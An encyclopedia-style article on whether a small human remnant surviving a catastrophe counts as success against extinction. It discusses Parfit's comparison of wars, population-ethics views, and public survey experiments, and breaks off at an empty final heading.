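# Whether the survival of a small human remnant counts as a success against extinction

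## What might survive a catastrophe: people, the species, culture and progress

The ethics of human extinction is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with whether and why the end of humanity would be bad. One problem in this field is whether humanity counts as surviving a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone and leaves only a small group, or remnant. The answer depends partly on facts, such as whether the remnant can last and rebuild, and partly on what made humanity worth saving.

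Suppose a war or a plague kills almost all of the eight billion people now alive. About four thousand survive, roughly one in two million, all in one fertile valley. They can feed themselves, and they have children.

A group of that size might well last. A minimum viable population is the smallest isolated group with a high chance, generally above 90%, of surviving for many generations. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, report estimates for humans from 150 to 40,000, and note that some researchers reject any fixed figure. They also cite genetic evidence, which other researchers dispute, that the human population once fell to perhaps 1,000 to 3,000. Living in one valley helps as much as the number does, because only survivors who are near one another can have children together. Four thousand people in small bunkers on three continents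 would have a much worse chance. Even so, Baum and colleagues think a population that stays small, including one in a single valley, is unlikely to escape every fatal disaster for thousands of years, though one with a continent to spread across could grow much larger.

### Four things that can survive

People who disagree about whether humanity has survived in the valley may have different things in mind: the people now alive, the human species, the culture those people inherited, or humanity's capacity for progress. Any of these can be lost while another survives.

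In the valley, almost all the individuals now alive are dead, but the species carries on. The species could also end without anyone dying early. If everyone on Earth freely chose to have no children, the last human being would die of old age in little more than a century. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, discusses this case by distinguishing Going Extinct, the process with whatever suffering and early death it involves, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Anyone who thinks only the process can be bad has no objection to a world of contented childless people. By contrast, the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who found nothing obviously wrong with celibacy, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes" in a passage that Torres quotes.

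*Homo sapiens* survives as long as enough of its members have children. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) describes a future in which no human organisms remain, but billions of minds run on computers. These minds descend from scans of human brains, and each has a psychology and a virtual body much like a person's. They might still speak Portuguese, argue about football and prove theorems, so culture and progress could continue without the species. Mogensen expects many people to judge this outcome very different in value from extinction as they usually picture it.

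Inherited culture means the particular languages, arts, knowledge, practices and memories that came down from before the catastrophe. It can survive in part, with one group's culture continuing while others' are lost. If the people in the valley are all hill farmers who share one language, their own songs and prayers continue without a break, but nearly everything that anyone else ever wrote sits in libraries they cannot reach. Inherited culture can also disappear while the capacity for progress remains. Two thousand years later, the farmers' descendants might have laboratories, novels and courts, yet be unable to read a line from before the catastrophe or sing any of the farmers' songs.

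That capacity is a society's ability to add to its knowledge, arts, technology and justice over generations. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives an example of its loss, at least in technology: a nuclear war or a pandemic leaves a much smaller population at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never re-emerges. Those people could still pass on their old stories. An ability is harder to observe than a population or a language, though. The people of the valley would probably invent very little in their first few winters, whether or not they would ever invent anything later.

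### Extinction, recovery and existential catastrophe

Extinction, in its plainest sense, is the death of the last human being, with no successors of any kind. But Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, notes that many futurists count humanity's successors as human, even wholly non-biological ones, so *Homo sapiens* could vanish without "human extinction" having happened. Two people can then agree that extinction would be terrible while one wants to preserve the species and the other would be happy for something better to replace it. Greaves adds that humanity will end at some point, if only because the universe will eventually become unable to support life, so the concern is an end that comes too early. None of this makes the people in the valley extinct, but it does affect how much would be at stake if they died out. Less would be at stake for someone who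 expects worthy successors of another kind.

Recovery is a remnant's return to something like the earlier population, technology or institutions. One of these can return without the others. Baum and colleagues distinguish survivors who have neither agriculture nor industry from survivors who farm but have no industry, and they treat the return of agriculture and of industry as separate steps. The descendants of the valley's survivors could fill a continent and still have no electricity, or have electricity and live under a tyrant. A prediction that "humanity would recover" is therefore vague unless the speaker specifies which kind of recovery they mean.

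An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys most of the value or potential of humanity's future, whether or not anyone survives it. The term goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, his 2002 definition of existential risk covers outcomes that would end intelligent life from Earth and those that would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Akova (2026), in *Not all extinctions are equal*, adopts a similar definition from the philosopher Toby Ord and also stresses that extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. Writers disagree about how to make the idea precise, but even the broad version has odd-looking consequences for the valley. If the valley's people never regain more than subsistence, the catastrophe was existential even though humanity survived. If their descendants rebuild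 everything in two thousand years and go on to flourish, it may not have been existential, even though it killed nearly eight billion people.

### Better than extinction, and good enough

People who argue about a remnant often treat two questions as one: whether a world with the remnant is better than a world with nobody, and whether the remnant is good enough for its survival to count as a success.

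Suppose, using arbitrary numbers, that the future humanity would otherwise have had is worth 100, extinction 0, and the valley 2. The valley is then better than extinction, but whether it counts as a success depends on where the threshold for success is set, which these numbers don't determine. One person might require a large share of what the catastrophe took away. Another might require a fixed minimum, such as a community whose members live decently and treat each other justly. The valley could meet the second standard while falling far short of the first. So someone can consistently hold that the valley is better than extinction without counting it as a success.

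The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, describes a case in which many people would probably give that pair of answers. A catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can just survive and reproduce but cannot rebuild the population. A classical utilitarian who adds up happiness must rank this above extinction, provided the survivors' lives are good on the whole. Finneron-Burns suspects that most people would still ask what the point was, and doubts that anyone working to prevent extinction would be satisfied to hear that a few happy people had survived. Both reactions seem reasonable, and they do not conflict. Finneron-Burns also concludes that humanity is over in such a case, which is a claim about what the word means. One can share the disappointment without accepting that claim, by saying that humanity has survived but the outcome is still a failure. The case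 also doesn't settle much about four thousand people who can still grow in number.

The survival of a remnant is not necessarily better than extinction. Mogensen remarks that any minimally plausible moral outlook must allow that some possible futures are so full of horrible lives that it would be better for humanity to end. If life in the valley were like that, and stayed like that, the remnant's survival would be worse than extinction.

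Whether a comparison or a threshold matters depends on what someone is trying to decide. A government considering whether to stock a refuge for a few thousand people needs a comparison: how much better than extinction the result would be, and what else the money could do. Someone judging whether the effort to protect humanity has worked needs a threshold for success. The best-known argument in this area, Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone, is about the sizes of the gaps between outcomes and doesn't provide such a threshold.

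### Five views of what gives survival its value

On the total view, an outcome is better the larger the sum of well-being in all the lives it ever contains. If N individuals ever live, with lifetime well-being u₁, u₂ and so on up to u_N, the value of the outcome is

V = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N.

It makes no difference to the sum when someone is born, and strictly it takes in every creature that has well-being, animals included.

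Neutrality about extra lives is the view that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. Many who hold it also think that adding a miserable person makes the world worse, and philosophers call this combination the procreation asymmetry. Mogensen uses an argument from the philosopher John Broome to show that "neither better nor worse" cannot mean "exactly as good". In the example, Afryea lives alone with a well-being of 5, and Beom-seok could be added with a well-being of either 5 or 6. If adding him left the world exactly as good, both larger worlds would be equal to the original and therefore to each other, even though he is better off in one of them and Afryea's life is the same in both. The more defensible reading is that the worlds with and without the extra happy person have no exact ranking.

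Some people think that a mere sum of happiness has little value and that the sciences, the arts and moral progress, which Sidgwick called the ideal goods, matter most. Mogensen discusses a broader family of such views, called perfectionism, on which excellence in pursuits like these is good in itself and distinct from well-being. A person might therefore sensibly give up one for the other, as Achilles did when he chose a short and glorious life at Troy over a long and contented one at home.

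Humanity has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, apart from its usefulness to anyone. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, treats trying to sustain humanity as the appropriate response to this value, and contrasts it with trying to maximise the number of happy lives. One can want a thing of final value to last without wanting more of it. James Fanciullo, a critic of the idea, calls it an "additional value" view because its defenders count the value of humanity itself in addition to the well-being of future people.

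Other philosophers start from the attachments of living people. Samuel Scheffler, quoted in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, argues that in one specific sense humanity's survival matters more to people than their own, because humanity's imminent disappearance would do more than their own would to undermine their ability to treat anything else as mattering. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, puts Scheffler's thesis more strongly, saying that people value the future even more than the present, without immediately noticing that they do. For Toby Handfield, the most important reasons for prolonging the species come from the particular attachments and projects of its last few generations. Such reasons are partial, meaning that they belong to the people who have the attachments and an impartial observer need not share them.

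## A war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people now alive, and a nuclear war that kills all of them. Each outcome is worse than the one before. Parfit expects most people to think that the first difference, between peace and the 99% war, is greater than the second difference, between the 99% war and the 100% war. He thinks the second difference is "very much greater".

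Parfit's reason is that what has happened so far may be only a tiny part of civilised history. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. He compares that whole possible history to a day, of which only a fraction of a second has passed. Ten thousand years out of a billion is equivalent to about 0.86 seconds out of a day.

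Parfit expects two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would say that extinction vastly reduces the possible sum of happiness. People who care most about Sidgwick's ideal goods would say that the highest achievements in science, art and justice are still to come. Parfit has particular hopes for non-religious ethics, which many people began to study systematically only around 1960. Mogensen is less sure about the arts, and leaves open whether anyone will ever surpass Shakespeare or Bach.

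Both groups care about what happens after the war. They can agree with Parfit only if the 1% who survive have descendants who produce the happiness or the achievements.

### What the ranking assumes about recovery

If 8 billion people are alive, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion, and the 100% war kills another 80 million. If only people now alive count, and every death counts the same, the difference between peace and the 99% war is 99 times the difference between the two wars. Parfit expects most people to say that the first difference is greater. They may be counting this way, in which case their arithmetic is correct.

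Now let F be the number of future lives that would follow under peace, and suppose peace makes them secure. Let r be the chance that the remnant recovers, meaning here that it regains the numbers and living standards that would let the same F lives follow. If it does not recover, count nothing for its future. Counting each life as one unit, the expected differences are:

first difference = 7.92 billion + (1 − r)F

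second difference = 0.08 billion + rF

Let F be the number of future lives if there is peace, and r the chance that those lives still follow a war that kills 99% of humanity. Compared with peace, the expected loss from that war is 7.92 billion people plus (1 − r)F future lives. If the war kills everyone instead, the additional loss is the last 80 million people plus the remaining rF. This second loss is larger than the first only if r is more than ½ + (3.92 billion ÷ F).

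For a large F, that threshold is effectively one half. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2020) uses 10¹⁷ as a fairly conservative estimate of the future population, or ten billion people per century for a billion years. If F were only 100 billion lives, the threshold would be about 0.54. If F were below 7.84 billion, even certain recovery would not be enough.

Parfit's claim is also stronger than "greater". With F at 10¹⁷, the ratio changes with r like this:

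| Chance of recovery (r) | Second difference ÷ first difference |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | almost exactly 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |
| 1 | about 12.6 million |

The second difference is therefore "very much greater" only if recovery is close to certain. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, makes that assumption openly. He counts years of life and supposes that the 80 million survivors grow back to a stable 10 billion within a thousand years. On his figures, the 99% war destroys a little under 8,000 billion years of life, and extinction destroys a further 9 billion billion or more, over a million times as much. If the survivors had only a one-in-ten chance of recovering, the loss from the 99% war would be about nine times the further loss from extinction.

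Eighty million survivors would be slightly fewer people than live in Germany, which may be why their recovery seems safe to assume. The same assumption can't be made for four thousand people in a valley. Parfit's ranking depends on an empirical forecast as well as a theory of value, so anyone who applies it to them needs a separate argument that their r is high.

Two of the simplifications matter. First, if peace offers only a chance p of reaching F, the threshold for r falls to about half of p, so humanity loses less of its future in the 99% war if its prospects were already poor. Second, someone who holds the total view would not count an unrecovered remnant's future as worthless, since its descendants may be happy too. On that view, r is better understood as the share of the future's value that the remnant can be expected to keep.

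The two differences always add up to 8 billion + F, whatever r is. Pessimism about recovery therefore makes the 99% war worse without making extinction any less bad compared with peace. Mogensen raises a related problem about what to compare extinction with. If a bus kills a young woman, her death looks like a small loss compared with being maimed in the same crash and dying a few weeks later. The philosopher Jeff McMahan proposes comparing her death with a case in which the crash never happened. Mogensen likewise proposes comparing extinction with a world that had no catastrophe, which in Parfit's case includes both differences.

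### A recovery in numbers but not in quality

Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, change the story so that humanity continues for millions of years after the war, but every life is only barely worth living. The survivors get through a long winter in close-knit tribes and inherit a ruined world. On the total view, the second difference, between the two wars, could still be the greater one, because enough lives barely worth living add up to a large sum of well-being.

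Parfit's late papers support the opposite conclusion. In them he argues that a sufficient number of people with a high quality of life is better than any number of people whose lives, though worth living, are much less good. High quality here includes art, science, deep love and friendship. If the 99% war permanently ends all of these, then more is lost between peace and that war than between that war and extinction. Parfit never drew this conclusion himself, but Beard and Kaczmarek derive it from principles he published at different times.

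Such a view may have absurd implications when outcomes are uncertain. If the best things in life outrank any amount of ordinary happiness, then even the tiniest chance of preserving them seems to outrank the certainty of making billions of people happier. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that a small chance of a superior good is only roughly comparable with a certain lesser good, so choosing the lesser good need not be a mistake. This makes the view less fanatical, but also vaguer about the middling chances of recovery that a real remnant might have. Beard and Kaczmarek say their proposal needs more work.

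### If extra happy lives do not count

Neutrality about extra lives, the view that adding happy people makes the world neither better nor worse, seems to take F out of the calculation. The first difference should then go back to being 99 times the second. The calculation would include the years of life the 80 million survivors keep, but not the lives of their descendants.

It turns out to be harder than that to keep the descendants out. One of Mogensen's examples, which builds on John Broome's work, shows why when it is moved into a war. The numbers are lifetime well-being:

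| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| The war kills Afryea | 5 | never exists |
| Afryea survives and has a son | 6 | 1 |
| Afryea and her son share equally | 5 | 5 |

Neutrality implies that the bottom row is not better than the top row, because the only change is an extra person with a good life. The bottom row is better than the middle row, since the same two people have more well-being in total and share it equally. If the middle row were better than the top row, the bottom row would also be better than the top row, which neutrality rules out. So Afryea's survival, together with her son's birth, is not better than her death. The supposedly neutral addition of Beom-seok has cancelled a real benefit to someone already alive. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy".

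If the 80 million survivors have children, someone who believes in neutrality about creating new people may have to say that the 99% war is not better than the war that kills everyone. They may also have to say that peace is not better than the 99% war, because peace brings new people into existence too. The two differences then can't be compared as a ratio of 99 to 1, and the outcomes may have no ranking at all.

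Several philosophers, including Wlodek Rabinowicz and Johann Frick, accept the greed and reject the assumption behind the complaint, that a change with one bad part and one neutral part must be bad overall. Mogensen shows that rejecting it answers an objection to the procreation asymmetry. Critics say that people who accept the asymmetry should welcome extinction, since some future people will surely be miserable and the happy ones count for nothing. Without the assumption, that argument fails, because a few wretched lives among a remnant's many good ones need not make its survival worse than extinction.

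But if neutrality is greedy, the extra lives can also cancel other reasons to favour the remnant, such as the final value of humanity. Neutrality therefore gives little support to the claim that a remnant's survival is better, all things considered, than extinction.

### Average well-being, and everyone else who has ever lived

According to average utilitarianism, the value of an outcome is the average well-being of everyone who ever lives in it. Suppose, leaving out the past and all animals, that each victim of the war has a lifetime well-being of 0.5 and everyone else has 1. The average is then 1 if peace lasts a billion years and 0.5 if the war kills everyone.

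Suppose the 80 million survivors never increase in number but live as well as people would have lived at peace, with 80 million births per century for a billion years. Their descendants come to 8 × 10¹⁴ people, far more than the dead, so the average is within about five millionths of 1. The first difference almost disappears, although the population never recovers. If the survivors instead live out their lives and have no children, the average is 0.505, and the first difference is again 99 times the second. On an average view, the result depends on how well the remnant's descendants live, and their number matters only because there must be enough of them to outweigh the dead.

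That indifference to size is part of both the appeal of average views and people's dislike of them. Parfit's case Hell Three, which Mogensen discusses, raises a worse problem. Sadistic tyrants make most people's lives much worse than nothing. If these people have children, the tyrants will make the children suffer slightly less. Average utilitarianism favours having the children, because they raise the average. By the same reasoning, a tormented remnant ought to continue as long as its children would suffer slightly less than everyone else. Defenders can point to experiments by Mogensen and colleagues, in which people comparing concrete populations tended to share this judgement. But the same people tended to reject it when the question was abstract, so this defence is weak.

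Tarsney and Thomas show that average views are much less indifferent to size once the average includes lives that nobody's choice can affect. They call these lives the background population. Suppose it contains Z lives with an average well-being of c, and someone adds n lives with an average of x. The overall average changes by

n(x − c) ÷ (Z + n).

If the background population Z is far larger than the number of added lives n, the denominator barely changes with n, so doubling n roughly doubles the change in the average. The average view then behaves like an additive view on which each life contributes its well-being minus a fixed critical level, in this case c, the average well-being of the background population. Tarsney and Thomas prove the same convergence for variable value views, which give each extra life less weight as the population grows.

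The real background population may be enormous. Tarsney and Thomas suppose that 100 billion mammals have been alive at any time in the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, and that a tenth of them die and are replaced each year. That gives about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals. If we add them to the example above with an average well-being of zero, a billion years of peace raises the overall average to about 0.13, while the small but contented remnant raises it to only about 0.0012. Peace now raises the average about a hundred times as much as the remnant does, although the remnant looked almost as good as peace before we included the mammals.

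Tarsney and Thomas's calculation applies to any catastrophe that drastically cuts the future population, whether it causes extinction or leaves a remnant that stays small. They compare securing 10¹⁷ future lives at welfare level 2 with raising the present ten billion people from level 1 to 1.5. Under average utilitarianism, securing the future lives is only about twice as good if there is no background population, about 4,000 times as good with 10¹³ background lives at level zero, and about 40 million times as good with 10²⁰. The last figure is nearly the same as on the corresponding additive view.

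It seems odd that long-dead mammals should affect how bad a nuclear war would be. An average utilitarian might avoid this by counting only lives in the causal future of the person choosing. Tarsney and Thomas answer that this abandons the aim of making the world as a whole better, and can put two people with the same values in conflict just because they choose at different times. An average utilitarian could also give animals less weight. But even after weighting mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, Tarsney and Thomas get a total of about 2.3 × 10¹³, thousands of times the number of people now alive.

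Given these replies, we cannot assume that an average view makes extinction a minor matter. But they do not show that a remnant's survival must be good. If the universe is full of flourishing alien civilisations, c could be higher than the well-being of the remnant's descendants, and each descendant would then lower the average.

### Where the badness of extinction lies

Torres sorts views about extinction into three families, which differ over how the last person's death affects the badness of a catastrophe. On nearly every view, a catastrophe gets worse as more people die. On an equivalence view, the last death adds no more badness than any other, because the badness of extinction consists entirely in the suffering and early deaths that bring it about. On a further-loss view, the last death adds more than any other, because extinction also takes away something beyond those lives. On a pro-extinctionist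 view, the last death makes the catastrophe less bad, because a world without people is better than a world with them.

On an equivalence view, a remnant has no special standing. Saving the last 80 million people on Earth matters as much as saving 80 million people from a war while billions of others live safely elsewhere. Likewise, the four thousand people in the valley matter as much as four thousand passengers on a cruise ship in peacetime. A remnant's survival may spare other people the despair of knowing that nobody will come after them, which ordinary disasters do not cause. But this suffering is part of the process of dying out, so it fits within the view.

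Many people will find the cruise ship comparison hard to accept because they think it is worse to lose four thousand people when they are the only ones left. An equivalence theorist can reply that extinction leaves nobody to be worse off, and that an outcome cannot be worse if it is worse for no one.

Parfit gives a separate reason to doubt that principle. He describes a community that chooses a risky energy policy, which causes a catastrophe centuries later. The choice also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people the catastrophe kills would never have existed under the safer policy. If their lives were worth living, the policy was worse for none of them, yet there is clearly an objection to it. So the absence of victims after extinction does not settle whether an empty world is a loss. Parfit's case does not prove that it is, because an equivalence theorist can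 object to the early deaths in the case and still see nothing bad in there being no people.

Both groups that Parfit expected to agree with him hold further-loss views. How much a remnant saves depends on which further loss is meant. Population growth matters a great deal on the total view. Frick values the continuation of humanity itself, which a remnant can preserve even if its numbers never recover, so on his view part of the second difference does not depend on r.

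The usual objection to the total view is that it makes the deaths of 7.92 billion people look trivial, since with F at 10¹⁷ they are less than a ten-millionth of the total. But one loss can be larger without the other being small, and Parfit never doubts that the 99% war would be far worse than peace. A theory of which outcomes are better also need not settle what anyone may do. Mogensen, for example, separates the two questions, and a prohibition on killing can hold regardless of which outcome is better.

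Most pro-extinctionists accept such a prohibition and would condemn both wars. But judging by value alone, they could rank the war that kills everyone as the better outcome if the survivors of the 99% war would have many descendants. The best-known argument for pro-extinctionism comes from the philosopher David Benatar, who holds that coming into existence is always a harm. He argues that the pain in a life is bad, while missing out on its pleasures is not bad for someone who never exists.

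Mogensen finds a flaw in this by comparing two lives, each with two periods. The first has a mild pleasure of 1 in each period. Benatar grants that a painless life like this is no worse than never existing. The second has a great pleasure of 5 in one period and a slight pain of −1 in the other. It seems better than the first, so it cannot be worse than never existing either. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would have to deny that it can ever be worth going through some pain for greater happiness later, which few people will believe.

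Pettigrew reaches a pessimistic conclusion without assuming that life is generally bad. A long future might be happy, but it might also be miserable, for example if a small oligarchy enslaves almost everyone. Efforts to secure a long happy future also make a long miserable one somewhat more likely. Pettigrew then questions the usual rule of maximising expected value. A birdwatcher who enjoys each new species equally might have to choose between a reserve where she will certainly see 49 and one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve has the higher expected number, 50, but choosing the first seems reasonable.

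The same caution can count against a remnant's survival. Suppose its descendants have a 60% chance of a future worth 1 and a 40% chance of one worth −1, with extinction at 0. The expected value of survival is 0.2, so survival is better. But under the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk, people may give extra weight to bad outcomes. On one simple version, a person starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability, which gives −1 + (0.6² × 2) = −0.28. Extinction is then better, unless the chance of the good future is above about 71%.

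Pettigrew argues that moral choices should be risk-averse in this way because they should reflect everyone affected's attitudes to risk, with more weight given to the cautious. Anyone who rejects that claim can accept the same probabilities and still keep the second difference positive. Even Buchak's theory does not always favour extinction. Pettigrew reports that Buchak used it in a 2019 lecture to argue that morality requires spending a fixed sum of money on lowering the chance of extinction rather than on improving the health of people alive today.

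## What people say when asked to compare near-extinction with extinction

Parfit expected most people to disagree with him and find the first difference greater. Nobody seems to have tested this until Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of his three outcomes to members of the British public, members of the US public and students at Oxford. They reported 2,507 participants.

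In a preliminary survey of 183 Americans, 78% called human extinction bad. When asked how strongly they felt that it needs to be prevented, respondents gave an average answer of 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. But someone can think extinction is very bad without thinking it is much worse than a catastrophe with survivors.

For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 1,251 British people online and split them at random into five groups. The 257 people in the control group ranked three outcomes from best to worst: (A) there is no catastrophe, (B) a catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and (C) a catastrophe immediately kills 100%. The 213 who ranked A best and C worst then answered the main question: "In terms of badness, which difference is greater", the one between A and B or the one between B and C? Most chose the first difference, as Parfit had predicted, and only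 50 (23%) chose the second.

The researchers made three changes to Parfit's wording. They replaced "peace" because the word has pleasant associations, left the type of catastrophe open because nuclear war was not their subject, and lowered the death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery more believable. An 80% death toll today would leave about 1.6 billion people, roughly the world's population in 1900. The answers are therefore weak evidence of how people would judge a remnant of four thousand.

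The main question also went only to people who had ranked extinction as the worst outcome, which excluded 17% of the British control group and 34 of the 99 students in the Oxford control group. In *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, a talk about the experiments, Schubert (2018) advised against reading much into the unexpected rankings, since online surveys always produce some puzzling answers. Some of these people may have been careless, but the rule also excludes anyone who sincerely thinks an empty world would be better than a devastated one.

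### Zebras, sterility and a better future

The other four groups read altered versions. Two of these were meant to weaken people's focus on the victims. In one, the catastrophe killed 80% or 100% of the world's zebras. The researchers expected people to feel less for an individual zebra than for a human being, while still caring about the species. In the other, the catastrophe killed nobody but left 80% or 100% of people unable to have children.

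The remaining two versions drew attention to the future. In one, the outcomes were unchanged, but participants were asked to "please remember to consider the long-term consequences". They were told that humanity could still have a long future if some people survived the catastrophe, because they might recover, but would have none after extinction. In the other version, outcome A led to a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. In outcome B, humanity returned to its original size and then enjoyed the same future. In outcome C, "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever".

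Schubert and colleagues repeated all five versions with 855 Americans. They gave only the plain and good-future versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows how many of those who ranked A first and C last found the second difference greater.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
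|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The zebra results suggest that sympathy for the victims partly explains people's answers to the plain version of the question. But replacing humans with zebras changes more than sympathy, because people are used to thinking of wild animals as species to conserve and may never have thought of humanity that way.

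The sterilisation version is a cleaner test because the victims are still human, and its results are weaker. In the US the rise was only ten percentage points and narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Nobody dies early in this version, yet most people in both countries found the first difference greater. Perhaps they were comparing the 80% who lose the chance to have children with the remaining 20%.

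The reminder contained nothing participants could not have worked out for themselves, yet it raised the share choosing the second difference by 27 points in Britain and 21 in the US. Many of the people giving the plain answer had therefore probably not thought it through. But the reminder pushes answers in only one direction. When someone at the talk asked about a version that would draw attention to suffering instead, Schubert said the team had not considered one. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how many participants noticed something they had neglected and how many took the text as a hint about which answer to give.

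The version with a very good future had the largest effect, but Schubert described it as a very strong manipulation. It promises a wonderful future, stresses the loss of knowledge and culture, and guarantees that the survivors recover. In the plain version, participants had to guess whether the survivors would recover, and those given the reminder were told only that recovery was possible. As with Parfit's wars, anyone who thinks recovery unlikely has reason to find the first difference greater, even if they value future lives highly. Some of the rise from 50% to 77% may therefore reflect a change in people's forecasts rather than in their values. Schubert acknowledged in the talk that participants may have doubted recovery. A version with guaranteed recovery and an ordinary future would help to separate the two explanations.

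### Inattention or conviction

If each change in the text only ever moves people towards judging the second difference greater, the British public divides roughly into quarters. One quarter judges the second difference greater without prompting, another does after a reminder, and a third does when a very good future is certain. The last quarter judges the first difference greater in every version.

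Schubert and colleagues think people give the plain answer mainly because they feel strongly for the victims, compare the immediate harm, and neglect what happens afterwards. The researchers therefore doubt that these answers express considered views. They also found that participants who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how well people resist answering without reflection, were more likely to choose the second difference. Low expectations of the future may also matter. The Americans in the preliminary survey expected the future to be about as good as the present, and those who expected a better one tended to think extinction worse (a correlation of 0.51). Schubert found this somewhat encouraging, since information can correct undue pessimism more easily than argument can change a deeply held moral conviction.

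A competing interpretation is that many people do believe, even after reflection, that people alive now matter more than people who might never exist. The best evidence comes from participants who had just read that humanity would flourish for a very long time unless it died out. Of these, 23% in Britain and 33% in the US still found the first difference greater, and they can hardly have overlooked the future. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that experts need strong arguments before they dismiss the public's moral intuitions as mistaken. They also note that Schubert and colleagues' results depend heavily on how the survey frames the question. This is a reason for caution about the majorities in both the good-future version and the plain one.

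Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) report that earlier research suggests people's moral attitudes typically favour the present. *Responsibility to future generations*, which uses four surveys covering 34 countries, finds that people also care about future generations, even when this requires some sacrifice from present ones. In surveys of 1,000 US adults described in Good Good Good's *New study*, people felt at least some moral concern for those up to about 28 generations ahead, or roughly 700 years. They guessed that other Americans' concern would stop at about 21 generations.

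But someone can care about future generations and still be neutral about extra lives. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, tested for this neutrality more directly. They asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of one million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy, and then to add one extremely happy person. Participants rated the change from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good, and the average was 5.06. In a second experiment with 369 people, the average was 5.64 for adding a happy person to an empty world and 4.74 for adding one to a world of ten billion.

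So most people's rankings probably do not come from strict neutrality. But the effect is modest in a full world, and the Americans in Schubert and colleagues' preliminary survey averaged only 4.45 when asked whether a new happy person makes the world better. Some people may still be neutral, and they could be among those who were not swayed by the promise of a perfect future.

Both readings are about why people answer as they do, and neither settles which difference is greater. People who think only of the victims might have the right answer for a poor reason, and people with a firm conviction might be wrong. The experiment also records only which difference people find greater, not by how much, so someone who thinks the second difference slightly greater gives the same answer as Parfit, who thought it very much greater.

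### How much priority people give to preventing extinction

The only published replications of the comparison seem to be the researchers' own. Later work has instead examined how important people think it is to prevent extinction. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the US and China. Three of the studies included a question about whether extinction in the next hundred years would be good or bad. In each, 66% to 70% of participants said it would be bad, 21% to 27% said neither good nor bad, and 7% to 9% said good.

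Participants rated three reasons why extinction would be bad as the strongest: the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. The first two concern more than the victims of the catastrophe, so many people seem to recognise a further loss when asked about extinction directly, even if they give it little weight when comparing a catastrophe that kills 80% of people with one that kills everyone.

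How highly people rank preventing extinction also depends on the question. Among 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when 251 other Americans ranked eight issues, reducing that risk came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

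The median estimate of the chance of human extinction this century was 5% in the US and 15% in China, so a belief that extinction was almost impossible does not explain why people ranked preventing it low. In the same survey, the median American said the chance would have to be 30% for preventing extinction to become the top priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

A preference for present lives does not by itself explain this ranking, because a 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths even without counting future lives. Participants may have doubted that governments could do much about the risk, or may not have been reasoning with probabilities. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rigorously examine moral preferences for people who already exist.

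Researchers tried to change people's priorities in two experiments. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, some participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. This lowered the median chance of extinction at which they would make preventing it the top priority from 20% to 9.5%. But it barely affected how they would divide resources between preventing extinction and addressing current problems. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the current problem) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the averages were 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it.

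In the second experiment, with 568 Americans, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an outcome by its size. The average priority was −0.69 with the training and −0.68 without it.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that these priorities may be relatively fixed, but their own results give some reason for doubt. The untreated groups in the two experiments, run about two months apart, fell on opposite sides of the midpoint. The questions came in a different order, which may have been enough to shift the answers.

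Much less is known about what philosophers think. In 2021, Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* announced an anonymous survey by Torres of about 50 questions, open to students and professors. The results do not seem to have been published, and Torres's list of publications, which runs to 2026, includes no paper on them.

Some of the answers are hard to interpret. One reader pointed out that the statement "A world without humanity would, all things considered, be good" could mean that such a world would be good in itself or that it would be better than a world with people. Someone who thinks an empty world is neither good nor bad would reject the first claim, but could accept the second if they expected humanity's future to be miserable.

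## A remnant that tries to rebuild

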